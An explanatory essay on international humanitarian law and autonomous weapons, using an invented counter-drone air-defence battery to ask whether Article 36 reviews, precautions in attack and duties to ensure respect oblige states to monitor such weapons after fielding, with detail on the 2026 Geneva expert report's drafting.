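# Monitoring autonomous weapons after deployment: what states owe, and why interactions between systems are hard to test

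## What these weapons are made of, and what happens before they are fielded

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. Engaging a target means using force against it, usually by firing. People still design the weapon, choose where to put it, switch it on and tell it what kind of target to look for. Such weapons are not new. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the most widely accepted definition includes anti-radiation missiles (which home in on enemy radar signals), missile-interception systems and even landmines.

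Many of these weapons are several machines joined together. An air-defence weapon needs separate parts to detect aircraft, tell friend from enemy, decide when to fire, and fire, and different companies often build them. *Weapons Systems*, a trade-press listing from Mobility Engineering Technology, lists a recent test that paired Lockheed Martin's PAC-3 missile with a Raytheon radar. Even if each company tests its own product thoroughly, the combination can behave in ways neither company foresaw.

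### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The closest thing to an agreed international description of these weapons is in a report that a Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus in Geneva on 4 September 2026. The report is not a treaty, and in November countries only opened a path towards an international agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The experts' characterisation covers only lethal systems. It describes such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention from its operator, and do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

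An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used a tighter phrase, a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The Chair of the talks maintained that the new wording, "operating together", means the same thing. Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. On Sari's reading, functional integration limited the weapon to the parts it needs to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. "Operating together" is looser, and it may be impossible to list in advance which parts make up the weapon. In a network of sensors and launchers, for example, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow. If Sari is right, the people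 who must test such a weapon will start without a fixed list of parts to test.

Delegates also argued over the verbs. When the draft covered systems that "select and engage" a target, the word "identify" was among the most debated matters of one week's session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a civil-society group that follows the talks. The Chair later restored the word, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Read literally, "identify" narrows the class, because it excludes a machine that fires only at objects a person has already identified.

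Outside Geneva, the disagreement over definitions is deeper. Lundgren and Wood sort the definitions into two families. The "standard" view, shared by the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross, requires only that the weapon can select and engage targets without further human input. "Demanding" views add further conditions. The philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, for example, require an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that also rewrites its own rules in use could hardly pass the tests and checks the law requires, so a definition that includes this ability prejudges whether autonomous weapons are lawful. They also find a gap in the standard view. It covers weapons that *can* select and engage targets, and on a strict reading a broken weapon cannot, so a rule based on this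 definition would stop applying when the weapon malfunctioned. They propose adding the words "if properly functioning" to the definition.

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, reject the category of autonomous weapons altogether. They argue that designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, so regulators should examine the separate autonomous capabilities and how they affect one another. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees no agreement in the American debate on what the term means. The broad definition is enough for asking how such weapons fail, so these disputes do not have to be resolved first. The advice to examine separate capabilities and their interactions is sound even for people who keep the category.

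### An invented battery

The example here is an air-defence battery that protects a military base near a town against drones. The battery and its figures are invented. Invented cases are common in this field, partly because real test records are usually secret. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) is a catalogue of them compiled for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

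The battery has six component systems, which are parts of the weapon that each do their own job and that engineers could test alone. Each can be in one of four operating states: normal, degraded (working with less range, speed or accuracy than specified), standby (powered but doing no work) or offline.

| Component system | Its job | What "degraded" might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Search radar | Detects flying objects and follows each one as a track | Jamming blinds it in one direction |
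| Friend-or-foe interrogator | Sends a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer | Replies arrive garbled |
| Classifier | Sorts tracks into drone, bird, crewed aircraft or unknown | It works from incomplete tracks |
| Data link | Exchanges tracks with neighbouring batteries | Messages arrive seconds late |
| Engagement controller | Decides whether and when to fire, and at what | It runs on a slower backup computer |
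| Interceptor | Flies out and destroys the target | Cold weather shortens its range |

An engagement roughly follows the order of the table. The radar detects an object, the interrogator challenges it, and the classifier assigns it to a category. The controller combines these results with data from neighbouring systems and, if its rules allow, launches an interceptor. Failure to answer the interrogator is only weak evidence that an object is hostile, since civilian aircraft and friendly aircraft with broken transponders don't answer either. A human supervisor watches a display and can halt an engagement, but the controller can launch without the supervisor's approval. The battery makes 2,000 classifications a month and 200 engagements a year, or about one engagement for every 120 classifications.

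Although the battery is meant to destroy drones, it probably falls within the Geneva characterisation of a *lethal* system, because debris can fall on the town and a wrong classification can bring down a crewed aircraft. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the 4 September session, the Chair told delegates that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It also makes no difference that a person told the battery to look for drones. The Chair distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have picked out and a class of targets from which the machine chooses, and "drones" is a class. Lundgren and Wood think the characterisation is far too broad and use falling debris as an example of how it covers weapons meant only for objects, though people living under the interceptors might disagree.

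The battery is also a system of systems, meaning a combination of component systems, often built and updated separately, that together perform a task none of them performs alone. NIST's *Weapons System* reproduces the official American definition of a weapons system, which covers the weapon together with the equipment, services and personnel it needs to be self-sufficient. That includes the supervisor at the display, so a test of the battery without that person is incomplete.

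### Three kinds of interaction

An interaction failure is a harmful result of how systems affect one another, and it can occur even when each system is working as specified. Conn and colleagues write that an error or unexpected output in one component can have a "domino effect" on another, and they expect the problem to grow with the number of components. They add that the cause is hard to find afterwards because the dependencies between parts are not always direct or linear. An investigator who examines each part separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

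Some interactions happen among the parts of one weapon. Suppose jamming pushes the battery's radar into its degraded state, in which it updates each track less often. The classifier's developers trained it on tracks with frequent updates, so it misidentifies a light aircraft with a sparse, jerky track as a drone, and the controller adds the crewed aircraft to its list of targets. The radar is still within its specification, and so is the classifier, whose error rate has not risen on the kind of data its specification names.

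Weapons on the same side also affect each other. A neighbouring battery might wrongly mark an object as hostile and send the track over the data link. The invented battery, whose own classification was uncertain, treats the message as independent evidence, raises its confidence and reports the object as hostile in turn. The neighbour then receives what looks like independent confirmation of its mistake. A state that owns both batteries could in principle examine the whole loop, but two different offices may have bought them. In other cases, an ally may own one of the batteries.

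The third possibility is an encounter with an opposing system, meaning an autonomous system of another party, whose design the fielding state does not know or control. The attacking drones might carry software that sends cheap decoys ahead, detects when the battery fires and changes course in response. Each machine responds to the other's responses, at a speed that leaves the supervisor little time to understand the pattern, let alone interrupt it. The state can study captured drones but must guess at the rest, because it cannot ask the manufacturer for the specification. The other side can also change the software overnight.

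The remedy therefore depends on who controls the interacting parts. When the radar and classifier disagree, a single programme office can order a fix. When two batteries form a loop, whoever runs them must agree on a fix. When the other system belongs to an opponent, the state can change only its own.

### From requirements to release

Fielding a weapon means releasing it to a state's forces for operational use. States organise and name the stages leading to it differently, but the usual order is requirements, component tests, integration tests, operational tests, legal review and release.

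The armed service that wants the weapon and the office that will buy it set the requirements, which cover what the weapon must do, against which targets and in what conditions, and what its crew must be able to see and stop. For the battery, one requirement might be that it never fires at an aircraft that has answered the interrogator correctly. According to a note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, on the page that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, keeps for the Geneva talks, procurement is when buyers specify how humans and machines will interact. Omissions are hard to repair later because testers measure the weapon against the requirements. If the requirements don't cover how the battery should behave when the data link lags, testers don't have to check. Conn and colleagues add that the requirements the buyer and maker negotiate may differ from those the designers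 worked to, and that the resulting changes can introduce new weaknesses.

The manufacturer of each part then tests it, normally with government engineers watching or checking the results. These tests check only whether a given radar, classifier or interceptor meets its own specification. They are comparatively cheap, and engineers can repeat them many times with recorded or simulated inputs. Their weakness is that these inputs may not match what the part will receive in use. For example, the classifier's maker needs a substitute for the radar's output, and the substitute may well be cleaner than real radar data.

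In integration tests, the lead contractor or the government's programme office joins the parts, usually in a laboratory and then on a firing range, to see whether they exchange data correctly and whether the whole performs its task. The firing of the PAC-3 with Raytheon's radar was one such test. Conn and colleagues want testers to examine how a capability interacts with the others, as well as confirm that it acts as expected. An integration team can do this only with the equipment it has, which includes the battery's six component systems and possibly a borrowed neighbouring battery, but not the enemy's newest drone.

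A test organisation independent of the programme ideally takes over for operational tests, and ordinary soldiers replace the engineers as crew. These tests are meant to show whether a unit can do its job with the weapon in conditions close to those of war, such as bad weather, friendly aircraft overhead and a supervisor at the end of a long shift. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS calls for states to include realistic simulations in their testing, and for training so that commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do.

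In a legal review, a state assesses whether the law would forbid it to use the weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this review of the states that have joined the protocol. Lawyers in the defence ministry or the armed service usually carry it out, and they depend on the testers for most of their facts. The review comes late in the list because it needs test results, but it should begin much earlier, and the Geneva draft applies it to study and development as well as to acquisition. A lawyer who objects while the requirements are still on paper can change the design. After the operational tests, the state can realistically only restrict the weapon's use, refuse it or send it back at great expense.

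Finally, a senior commander, official or minister decides whether to release the weapon for use. That person has to weigh what the tests and the review left uncertain against the danger of leaving troops without the weapon, and will usually attach operating limits, which specify the places, times, target types, system states and number of engagements for which the state approves its use.

The United States has recently given more weight to the danger of fielding weapons too late. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought to speed up the buying and fielding of counter-drone weapons, autonomous or not. Senior officials must record any delay or denial of their requests to employ such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. Completed legal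 reviews go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The concern about delay is reasonable, because drones can kill people at a base without defences, but the harm from a hasty release appears later, once the weapon is in use. Detecting it requires monitoring in service, which means collecting and examining data on a fielded weapon's behaviour to find departures from what the tests and reviews assumed.

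Suppose the hypothetical battery went through all six steps without a serious fault. Six months later, the radar's maker has released new software, the neighbouring battery has a different classifier, and the drones crossing the border fly in a way nobody tested on the range. Each of these may or may not be a material change, meaning a change to the system or its use large enough to undermine the earlier tests or legal review. What does the state still have to do now that the battery has passed its tests?

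## Deciding whether the law requires monitoring after fielding

The easiest case to judge is a battery that has not changed. Six months after release, the radar still runs the tested software, the neighbouring battery is the same, and nobody has moved anything. If the state leaves the battery to its crew and collects no data on how it behaves, has the state broken the law?

No article of the Geneva Conventions or Additional Protocol I requires a state to monitor a weapon's performance after fielding it. Any such duty has to follow from rules with other purposes, chiefly the review of new weapons, the protection of civilians during operations, and the state's general obligation to make its forces obey the law. Those rules oblige a state to act on what it learns about a weapon, and probably to keep some records. They are a much weaker basis for requiring a state to routinely collect and compare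 the data that engineers would want.

### Article 36 and the word "adoption"

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state to determine whether it could lawfully use a new weapon or way of fighting. The duty applies to its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The review covers more than the munition. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, treats Israel's Iron Dome, an air-defence system much like the invented battery, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain connects identifying a projectile to engaging it. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) lists data links and software for processing target data among the things that need legal review. The battery's reviewers should therefore have examined the radar, the classifier and the data link as well as the interceptor.

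Article 36 covers the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a new weapon, all of which happen before it enters service. Buchan takes adoption, the last of the four, to mean that the review must precede entry into service. *Legal Review of New weapons*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), likewise describes a duty to review weapons before deploying them to the armed forces. The battery is past all four stages, and after six months in use it is hard to call it new. On the plain wording, the state finished its work under Article 36 on the day of release.

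Buchan defends this reading, arguing that a weapon already in service becomes "new" again only after a material change, so states do not have to review AI-enabled weapons continuously. Whether a software update or a learning algorithm causes such a change is a separate question. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, likewise ties the duty to review to the development, purchase or modification of a weapon.

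Others want the review to continue. Buchan names two of them: Australia's defence department, whose guide extends the review of autonomous weapons to their "in-service use", and the lawyer Damian Copeland with colleagues. Copeland's thesis at the Australian National University, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, concludes that the traditional review cannot establish whether an autonomous weapon is lawful, because the weapon carries out functions regulated by the rules on using force in armed conflict, and the traditional review does not examine those rules in detail. Copeland would therefore add a "functional review" of those functions and spread the process over three stages. The informative stage is for telling designers what the law requires, the determinative stage is for deciding whether the weapon is lawful before its use in conflict, and the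 governance stage is for monitoring its legality during use.

The governance stage comes closest to a duty to monitor an unchanged weapon. Copeland offers it as a way for states to fulfil Article 36, which is a stronger claim than calling it good practice. But the argument is about what states should add to their procedures, and it doesn't resolve the difficulty with the word "adoption".

The ICRC's position supports this side less than it first appears to. According to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, the ICRC holds that the obligation to review is ongoing. But the passage Buchan quotes from the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews concerns modifications to existing weapons, and nobody has modified the battery.

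### When the evidence contradicts the review

The better reply to Buchan starts from the fact that a legal review is partly a prediction. The ICRC's commentary limits the review to the weapon's "normal or expected use", since almost any weapon can be misused unlawfully and no state can foresee every misuse. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide, reviewers cannot assess a means of warfare in isolation from how forces expect to use it. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), write that a reviewer must be able to foresee the capability's effects in normal or expected circumstances. They warn that AI makes this harder because its performance can be unreliable and difficult to evaluate.

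So the approval depends on factual assumptions that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose the reviewers approved the battery after tests in which the classifier got one track in 1,000 wrong. At 2,000 classifications a month, they would have expected two errors a month. In service, the supervisors record about ten a month for six months, and several of them are light aircraft from a flying club that the classifier marked as drones. The battery has not changed, but the state approved it believing that its error rate was a fifth of what it is in service.

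Backstrom and Henderson (2013), in *New capabilities in warfare*, cite a 2008 report by a US defence advisory task force, which found that automatic target-recognition systems had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable with real data after deployment. The software is far better in 2026, but laboratory data can still differ from what a radar detects over a particular town. Backstrom and Henderson want lawyers, engineers and operators to work together on reviews, and lawyers to help write guidelines for using the weapon. Buchan also accepts much of the factual premise, writing that an AI system's compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain why it performed well in tests.

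States must perform their treaty obligations in good faith. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) goes further and describes Article 36 itself as codifying a customary duty to implement rules in good faith. The paper uses good faith to explain why states should check weapons before deployment. Applying it to evidence that emerges later is a short further step. If a state knows that its determination rested on the wrong error rate and leaves it in place, it can hardly maintain that it has determined whether the use of *this* weapon would be lawful.

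Buchan also makes a concession that weakens the idea that the duty ends at adoption. Buchan holds that a state must carry out a new review when its international obligations change, for instance because it joins a new treaty, and this seems to apply even if the weapon is unchanged. If a new rule can require another review of an unchanged weapon, why can't proof that the first review was wrong? Buchan could answer that a new rule raises a question nobody has reviewed, whereas new evidence concerns a question the state has already answered. That reply has some force, but it would let a wrong answer stand merely because the state gave it before adopting the weapon.

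However, the good-faith argument supports only a duty to act on evidence that contradicts the review, not a duty to collect it. A state that never records the classifier's mistakes will never have to reconsider, which rewards ignorance. A court might stretch good faith to avoid this result, but the wording of Article 36 doesn't compel it to. It is reasonable to infer from Article 36 that a state must revisit the review when contrary evidence arrives, but a duty under the article to look for that evidence is still only a proposal.

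The legal review can at least make contrary evidence easier to recognise. Buchan wants reviewers to tell commanders the conditions in which a weapon can comply with the law. Buchan's example is an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly at high speed in bad weather. Buchan also quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting, where participants observed that users who know the conditions of a review can better judge when another is due. If the battery's supervisors knew that the reviewers had assumed two errors a month, they would know that ten in a month was a reason to call the lawyers.

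### States that have not joined the Protocol

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states party to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not among them. They would still have to follow the article's rule if it were part of customary international law, which arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it.

Whether the Article 36 duty to review weapons is also customary law is disputed. In favour, Buchan cites the Protocol's very wide membership and a similar duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, an early agreement on exploding bullets. The evidence against includes the fact that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews. The true number may be higher because states usually keep their reviews secret, but most parties to the Protocol probably do not comply with Article 36. The Baxter paradox is a further,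 logical difficulty. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of the treaty, and the conduct of those few counts for more.

That behaviour supports the sceptics. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to make sure that it uses only lawful weapons, but says that Article 36 does not bind it. These are the only two states outside the Protocol known to carry out reviews, and neither accepts that custom obliges it to do so. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* reports that lawyers do not generally regard the article as customary law. If the United States owned the invented battery, the argument from good faith would therefore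 have no treaty duty to rely on, and any legal duty to monitor the battery would have to come from another source.

### Constant care and precautions in attack

Article 57 of the Protocol governs how forces fight, regardless of the type or age of their weapons. Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects "in the conduct of military operations". Under its second paragraph, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian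 harm would be excessive.

"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, and Buchan notes that the commander is often the best judge of that. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty to verify targets is also customary law, so it binds the United States and Israel too.

Constant care sounds most like a duty to monitor. Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja argued on the ICRC's blog in 2018 that it creates obligations of its own, including for functions such as navigation that have nothing to do with firing, though some lawyers read it only as an introduction to the rules on attacks. Jenks and Liivoja rely on a study group of the International Law Association, which called it "a positive and continuous obligation aimed at risk mitigation and harm prevention" and concluded that states fulfil it by exercising due diligence. If a state's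 battery fired 200 times a year beside a town and the state never checked what it hit, it would be odd for the state to claim due diligence.

Article 57 requires constant care in the conduct of military operations. The ICRC commentary that Jenks and Liivoja quote defines these broadly, as troop movements and anything else that armed forces do "with a view to combat". In a war, a battery on alert is part of an operation, so constant care covers it for as long as it is switched on. Before the war, Article 57 does not apply. Other cases are less clear. If an analyst at the defence ministry compares three months of error rates while the war goes on elsewhere, one can argue either way about whether that is part of the conduct of operations. Jenks and Liivoja interpret the duty broadly, since they think it requires engineers to design autonomous vehicles with civilian safety in mind, long before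 combat. If the duty covers design, it can also cover the analyst's work.

A commenter on their post suggests a more modest version, and expects states to accept a duty to use the assets they already have more readily than a duty to acquire new ones. This distinction could matter a good deal for the battery. If the engagement controller already stores every track and decision, reading the stored data takes little effort and is hard to call impracticable. Fitting new recording equipment to every radar is a much larger demand, and constant care is a weak basis for it.

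The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies over a shorter timescale. If the controller is about to launch at a supposed drone and the object returns a valid friendly code to the interrogator, the supervisor must halt the engagement. This requires that somebody is watching or that the battery can break off the attack by itself. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that almost all autonomous weapons currently have human operators who supervise them in real time and can intervene.

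Supervision of this kind is different from monitoring in service. The supervisor sees one engagement at a time and has to cancel it only if a problem "becomes apparent". A pattern spread over six months and four shifts of supervisors may never become apparent to any of them. Still, a supervisor who knew that the classifier often mistook slow light aircraft for drones would check the next slow track more carefully, so the records would help the crew carry out a duty they clearly have.

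### Whether a commander can comply without data

Lawyers disagree about when a commander must verify the targets of an autonomous weapon, because the weapon finds them only after activation. In the ICRC's view, only people can decide whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they must decide before activating it. Commanders must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law wherever and whenever the weapon is active.

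Sari objects that nobody can verify a target that, for them, does not yet exist. Sari argues that the duty attaches to the particular object the weapon is about to strike and remains in force after activation. Verification has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding which legal category the object falls into, and establishing that this particular object belongs to that category. With the invented battery, people decide beforehand that hostile drones are military objectives, and the battery then does most of the sensing and matching.

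The need for monitoring hardly depends on whether the ICRC or Sari is right. A commander who must foresee every possible strike during the night, as the ICRC demands, needs to know how the classifier treats light aircraft. If Sari is right, the classifier does part of the verification itself, and the commander needs grounds for relying on it. Either way, the commander needs to know how the machine behaves, and after six months the best evidence is what it has done.

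Sari's comparison of two weapons shows why this is pressing for the battery. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area searching for enemy radars, recognises a target by its radar emissions, which are also what makes it a target. A weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, which recognises targets from images, relies on learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. The battery's classifier also relies on substitute features. It infers that an object is a drone from its size, speed and flight path, and a small aircraft flying slowly into the wind may look much the same.

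Several sources bear on how current a commander's knowledge must be. Sari quotes the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, which lists among the feasible precautions a review of the "accuracy and reliability" of the information behind a targeting decision. A manual on air and missile warfare calls for sources that are "sufficiently up-to-date and reliable". The ICRC wants information collected and analysed right up to the launch of an attack, and warns that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions by themselves. These passages are mainly about intelligence on targets, such as photographs of a bridge. For the battery, though, the classifier's output is the intelligence on the target, and a six-month-old test report is poor evidence of its reliability if crews have since seen it fail. There is no agreed period for which such a report remains valid. A 2021 study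 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Sari cites, treated as open questions how long an advance assessment stays valid after activation and whether someone must keep it current.

Civilian harm raises the same problem, because before an attack the commander must estimate the expected damage from falling debris. Suppose the tests predicted that nearly all of it would land within 500 metres of the interception. After six months and about 100 engagements, someone could check that prediction against where the debris fell. If pieces regularly land 900 metres away, the commander's estimates are all too low, and nobody will know unless someone has measured the distances.

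The commander does have a defence. In the 2003 *Galić* judgment, excerpted by Backstrom and Henderson, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that whether an attacker may treat a normally civilian object as a military one depends on what is reasonable to believe in the attacker's circumstances, "including the information available to the latter". A battery commander who has a good test report, a valid legal review and no complaints from the crew has probably done what is feasible. If three supervisors then report misidentified light aircraft, a commander who keeps the battery on its old settings is no longer doing what is feasible.

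In discussing the rule against excessive civilian harm, Sari suggests that forces could bring people back into the decision, which slows the weapon down, or program it to disengage when it detects a risk to civilians, which limits its usefulness. The second commander could therefore require the battery's supervisor to approve every launch at a slow track, or have the controller hold fire whenever the track might be a crewed aircraft, and accept that a few drones will get through.

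Article 57 therefore requires commanders to use what they know and to seek what they can practicably find out. This duty has little effect when the information never reaches them. If twelve identical batteries each misidentify one light aircraft a month, each commander sees an occasional mistake, and only someone who collects all twelve sets of records will see a fault in the classifier. The ministry usually decides whether anyone does this.

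### Duties to supervise and to ensure respect

The four Geneva Conventions share the same first article, known as common Article 1. Both it and Article 1 of Additional Protocol I require states "to respect and to ensure respect" for these treaties "in all circumstances", which includes peace as well as war. Common Article 1 binds the United States and Israel as parties to the Conventions, and Buchan considers the rule to be customary law as well.

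In 2019 the ICRC argued that the duty to review new weapons also follows from common Article 1. Buchan partly agrees. To ensure respect for the law, a state must keep its forces from deploying weapons whose use would always break it and restrict those whose use would sometimes break it, so it must examine weapons before fielding them. But Buchan endorses Jevglevskaja's warning that it is "fallacious" to treat this duty as identical to the one in Article 36. The Article 36 duty begins earlier, while a weapon is still under study, and covers all the international law that applies to the state. Deriving a complete monitoring programme from the duty to ensure respect requires the same caution.

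Even so, common Article 1 is a better foundation than Article 36 for a duty concerning unchanged weapons. It does not contain the words "new" or "adoption", and Buchan's reasoning also applies after fielding, since a duty to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield can hardly end when a weapon arrives there. Once the ministry learns that the classifier cannot reliably tell light aircraft from drones, it must restrict, repair or withdraw the battery. It is much less clear how hard the ministry must look for such faults, because the obligation is general and leaves the means to the state.

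Article 80 of the Protocol is more specific. States must take "all necessary measures" to carry out their obligations, give orders and instructions to ensure that their forces observe the law, and supervise the execution of those orders. Suppose one of the battery's operating limits is an order, meant to protect civilian aircraft, not to launch without the supervisor's approval while the radar is degraded. Nobody above the crew can tell whether the crew obeyed without a record of the radar's state and the supervisor's decision for each of the 200 engagements a year, so a duty to supervise such an order comes close to a duty to keep records.

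Article 80's duty of supervision does not extend to the classifier, however. It covers how people carry out orders, and the crew may follow every order while the classifier makes ten errors a month. Monitoring the classifier could be read as one of the article's "necessary measures". That reading is fair for a weapon that makes so many of its own decisions near civilians, but a ministry could argue that only careful tests and a good legal review were necessary.

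Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol by members of the armed forces under their command and other persons under their control, to suppress such breaches where necessary, and to report them. A battery is not one of these persons, and an honest, reasonable mistake about a target is not automatically a breach. The article becomes relevant when people keep using the battery in a way they know to be unlawful, for example by leaving automatic launch on after repeated reports of misidentified civilian aircraft. A commander who is aware that subordinates are about to commit a breach must take steps to prevent it.

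Under the neighbouring Article 86, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take feasible measures against it. They can be responsible even if they left the supervisors' notes unread. Because the rule concerns information they already have, the two articles together support a working channel for reports from the crew to the commander and onwards, but not a duty to generate new data.

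Someone other than the state may also hold the data. Goussac and Liivoja point out that a weapon's developer may have extensive performance data, and that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent it from sharing them. They are discussing legal reviews, which remain the state's obligation however much industry contributes, but the same problem arises after fielding. If the radar's maker receives the fault logs and the ministry has no right to see them, the ministry cannot properly supervise the weapon it bought, and it would be hard for it to use the contract as an excuse after agreeing to the terms.

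### What is settled and what is not

The table sorts the possible duties by what the state would have to do with the battery. It covers the case where the state is a party to Additional Protocol I and the battery itself has not changed.

| What the state or its forces would do | Main legal basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Review the whole battery before release | Article 36 | Settled |
| Halt an engagement once the target is plainly civilian | Article 57 | Settled, during armed conflict |
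| Restrict or stop using the battery once reports show a serious fault | Article 57; common Article 1 | Settled in principle during conflict; how much evidence is enough remains open |
| Keep records that show whether crews obeyed the operating limits | Article 80 | Reasonable inference |
| Reopen the legal review when service data contradict it | Article 36 read in good faith; common Article 1 | Reasonable inference, though Buchan ties new reviews to material change |
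| Examine data that the battery already stores | Constant care; common Article 1 | Reasonable inference in wartime, weaker in peacetime |
| Install new equipment to measure performance throughout the battery's life | Constant care; "necessary measures" under Article 80 | Proposal |
| Run a permanent legal governance stage | Copeland's expanded review | Proposal |

The entry on stored data deserves the most debate. A state that left this battery's logs unread during a war would have trouble showing that it had taken constant care. Due diligence normally grows with the danger, and this battery makes 2,000 classifications a month next to a town and can launch without anyone's approval. It may also already store evidence of its own mistakes. A ministry lawyer could argue that the state tested the battery, reviewed it and trained the crew, and that no article requires anything more until somebody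 reports a problem. That argument may be good enough for a simple weapon that rarely fires and operates far from civilians, but it is a poor one for this battery.

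## Checking what states have agreed to and ordered

States can fill gaps in the treaties by making further agreements or by giving orders to their own forces. The ministry that owns the invented battery should therefore check what its government has accepted internationally, and then its own directives.

The most recent international text is the report that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in Geneva on 4 September 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and a few other arms. All 128 parties to the treaty agreed to the report, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Its core is a "set of elements of an instrument", or material for a future agreement. The group had no mandate to decide whether that agreement would be binding.

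The report appears to contain no request that states monitor the weapons they have fielded. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS had none. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts, shows the Chair going through the main changes to the revised draft of 3 September without mentioning such a request. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report the following week. His summary covered the definition of the weapons, the application of the law of armed conflict, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle, and accountability. Monitoring in service would fit easily under the measures to reduce risk, but he did not mention it.

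The group's 2023 report already held, in general terms, that states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The battery must therefore remain lawful, but this language doesn't specify how the ministry can find out whether it has.

### From the December draft to the adopted report

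Under the December draft, states "should" carry out testing, legal reviews and reviews of modified weapons before deployment and, as applicable, "throughout the entire life cycle". The part on accountability used the stronger verb "must" for investigating incidents. The verbs changed during the negotiations. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed paragraphs that still contained "must" and said there were others, according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

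| Measure | December 2025 draft | Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Türkiye's list, 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | "should" | "must", in accordance with each state's obligations | Included |
| Review of modifications | "should", if the impact is "significant" | "must", if the impact is "material" | No separate mention |
| Testing and evaluation | "should" | "should" | Not included |
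| Internal mechanisms for incidents | "must" | "must" | Not included |
| Monitoring of fielded weapons | No provision | None in the Chair's account | No mention |

The earlier version of the clause on legal reviews used "should" and applied to every state. The September version used "must", but applied to states "in accordance with" their obligations, so a government that recognises no duty to review weapons can accept it without changing anything. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, understood the clause this way.

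Two smaller edits matter more for a battery already in service. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 2 September, the United States asked for the word "new", because states review new weapons, and objected to the phrase "across the life cycle", because Article 36 names particular stages. The next day the American delegate thanked the Chair for including "new". The United Nations transcript for that afternoon shows that when India read out the clause's opening words, with a small amendment of its own, they no longer mentioned the life cycle. These edits matter because an unchanged battery is hard to call new six months after release, although it is plainly still in its life cycle.

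The clause on modifications met more opposition. Pakistan thought it mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. New Zealand said the draft was circular, because a state may have to review a modification to learn whether its impact is substantial enough to require a review. The Chair adopted "material", a standard that the British delegate had called more familiar to legal reviewers in a session recorded in another United Nations transcript. The United States still said on 3 September that it could not accept the clause, and Russia still wanted to delete it as redundant. The United States had proposed instead that states "should" review modifications that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. Both versions would cover the radar's new software if its effect were large enough, but not a classifier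 that has been wrong all along.

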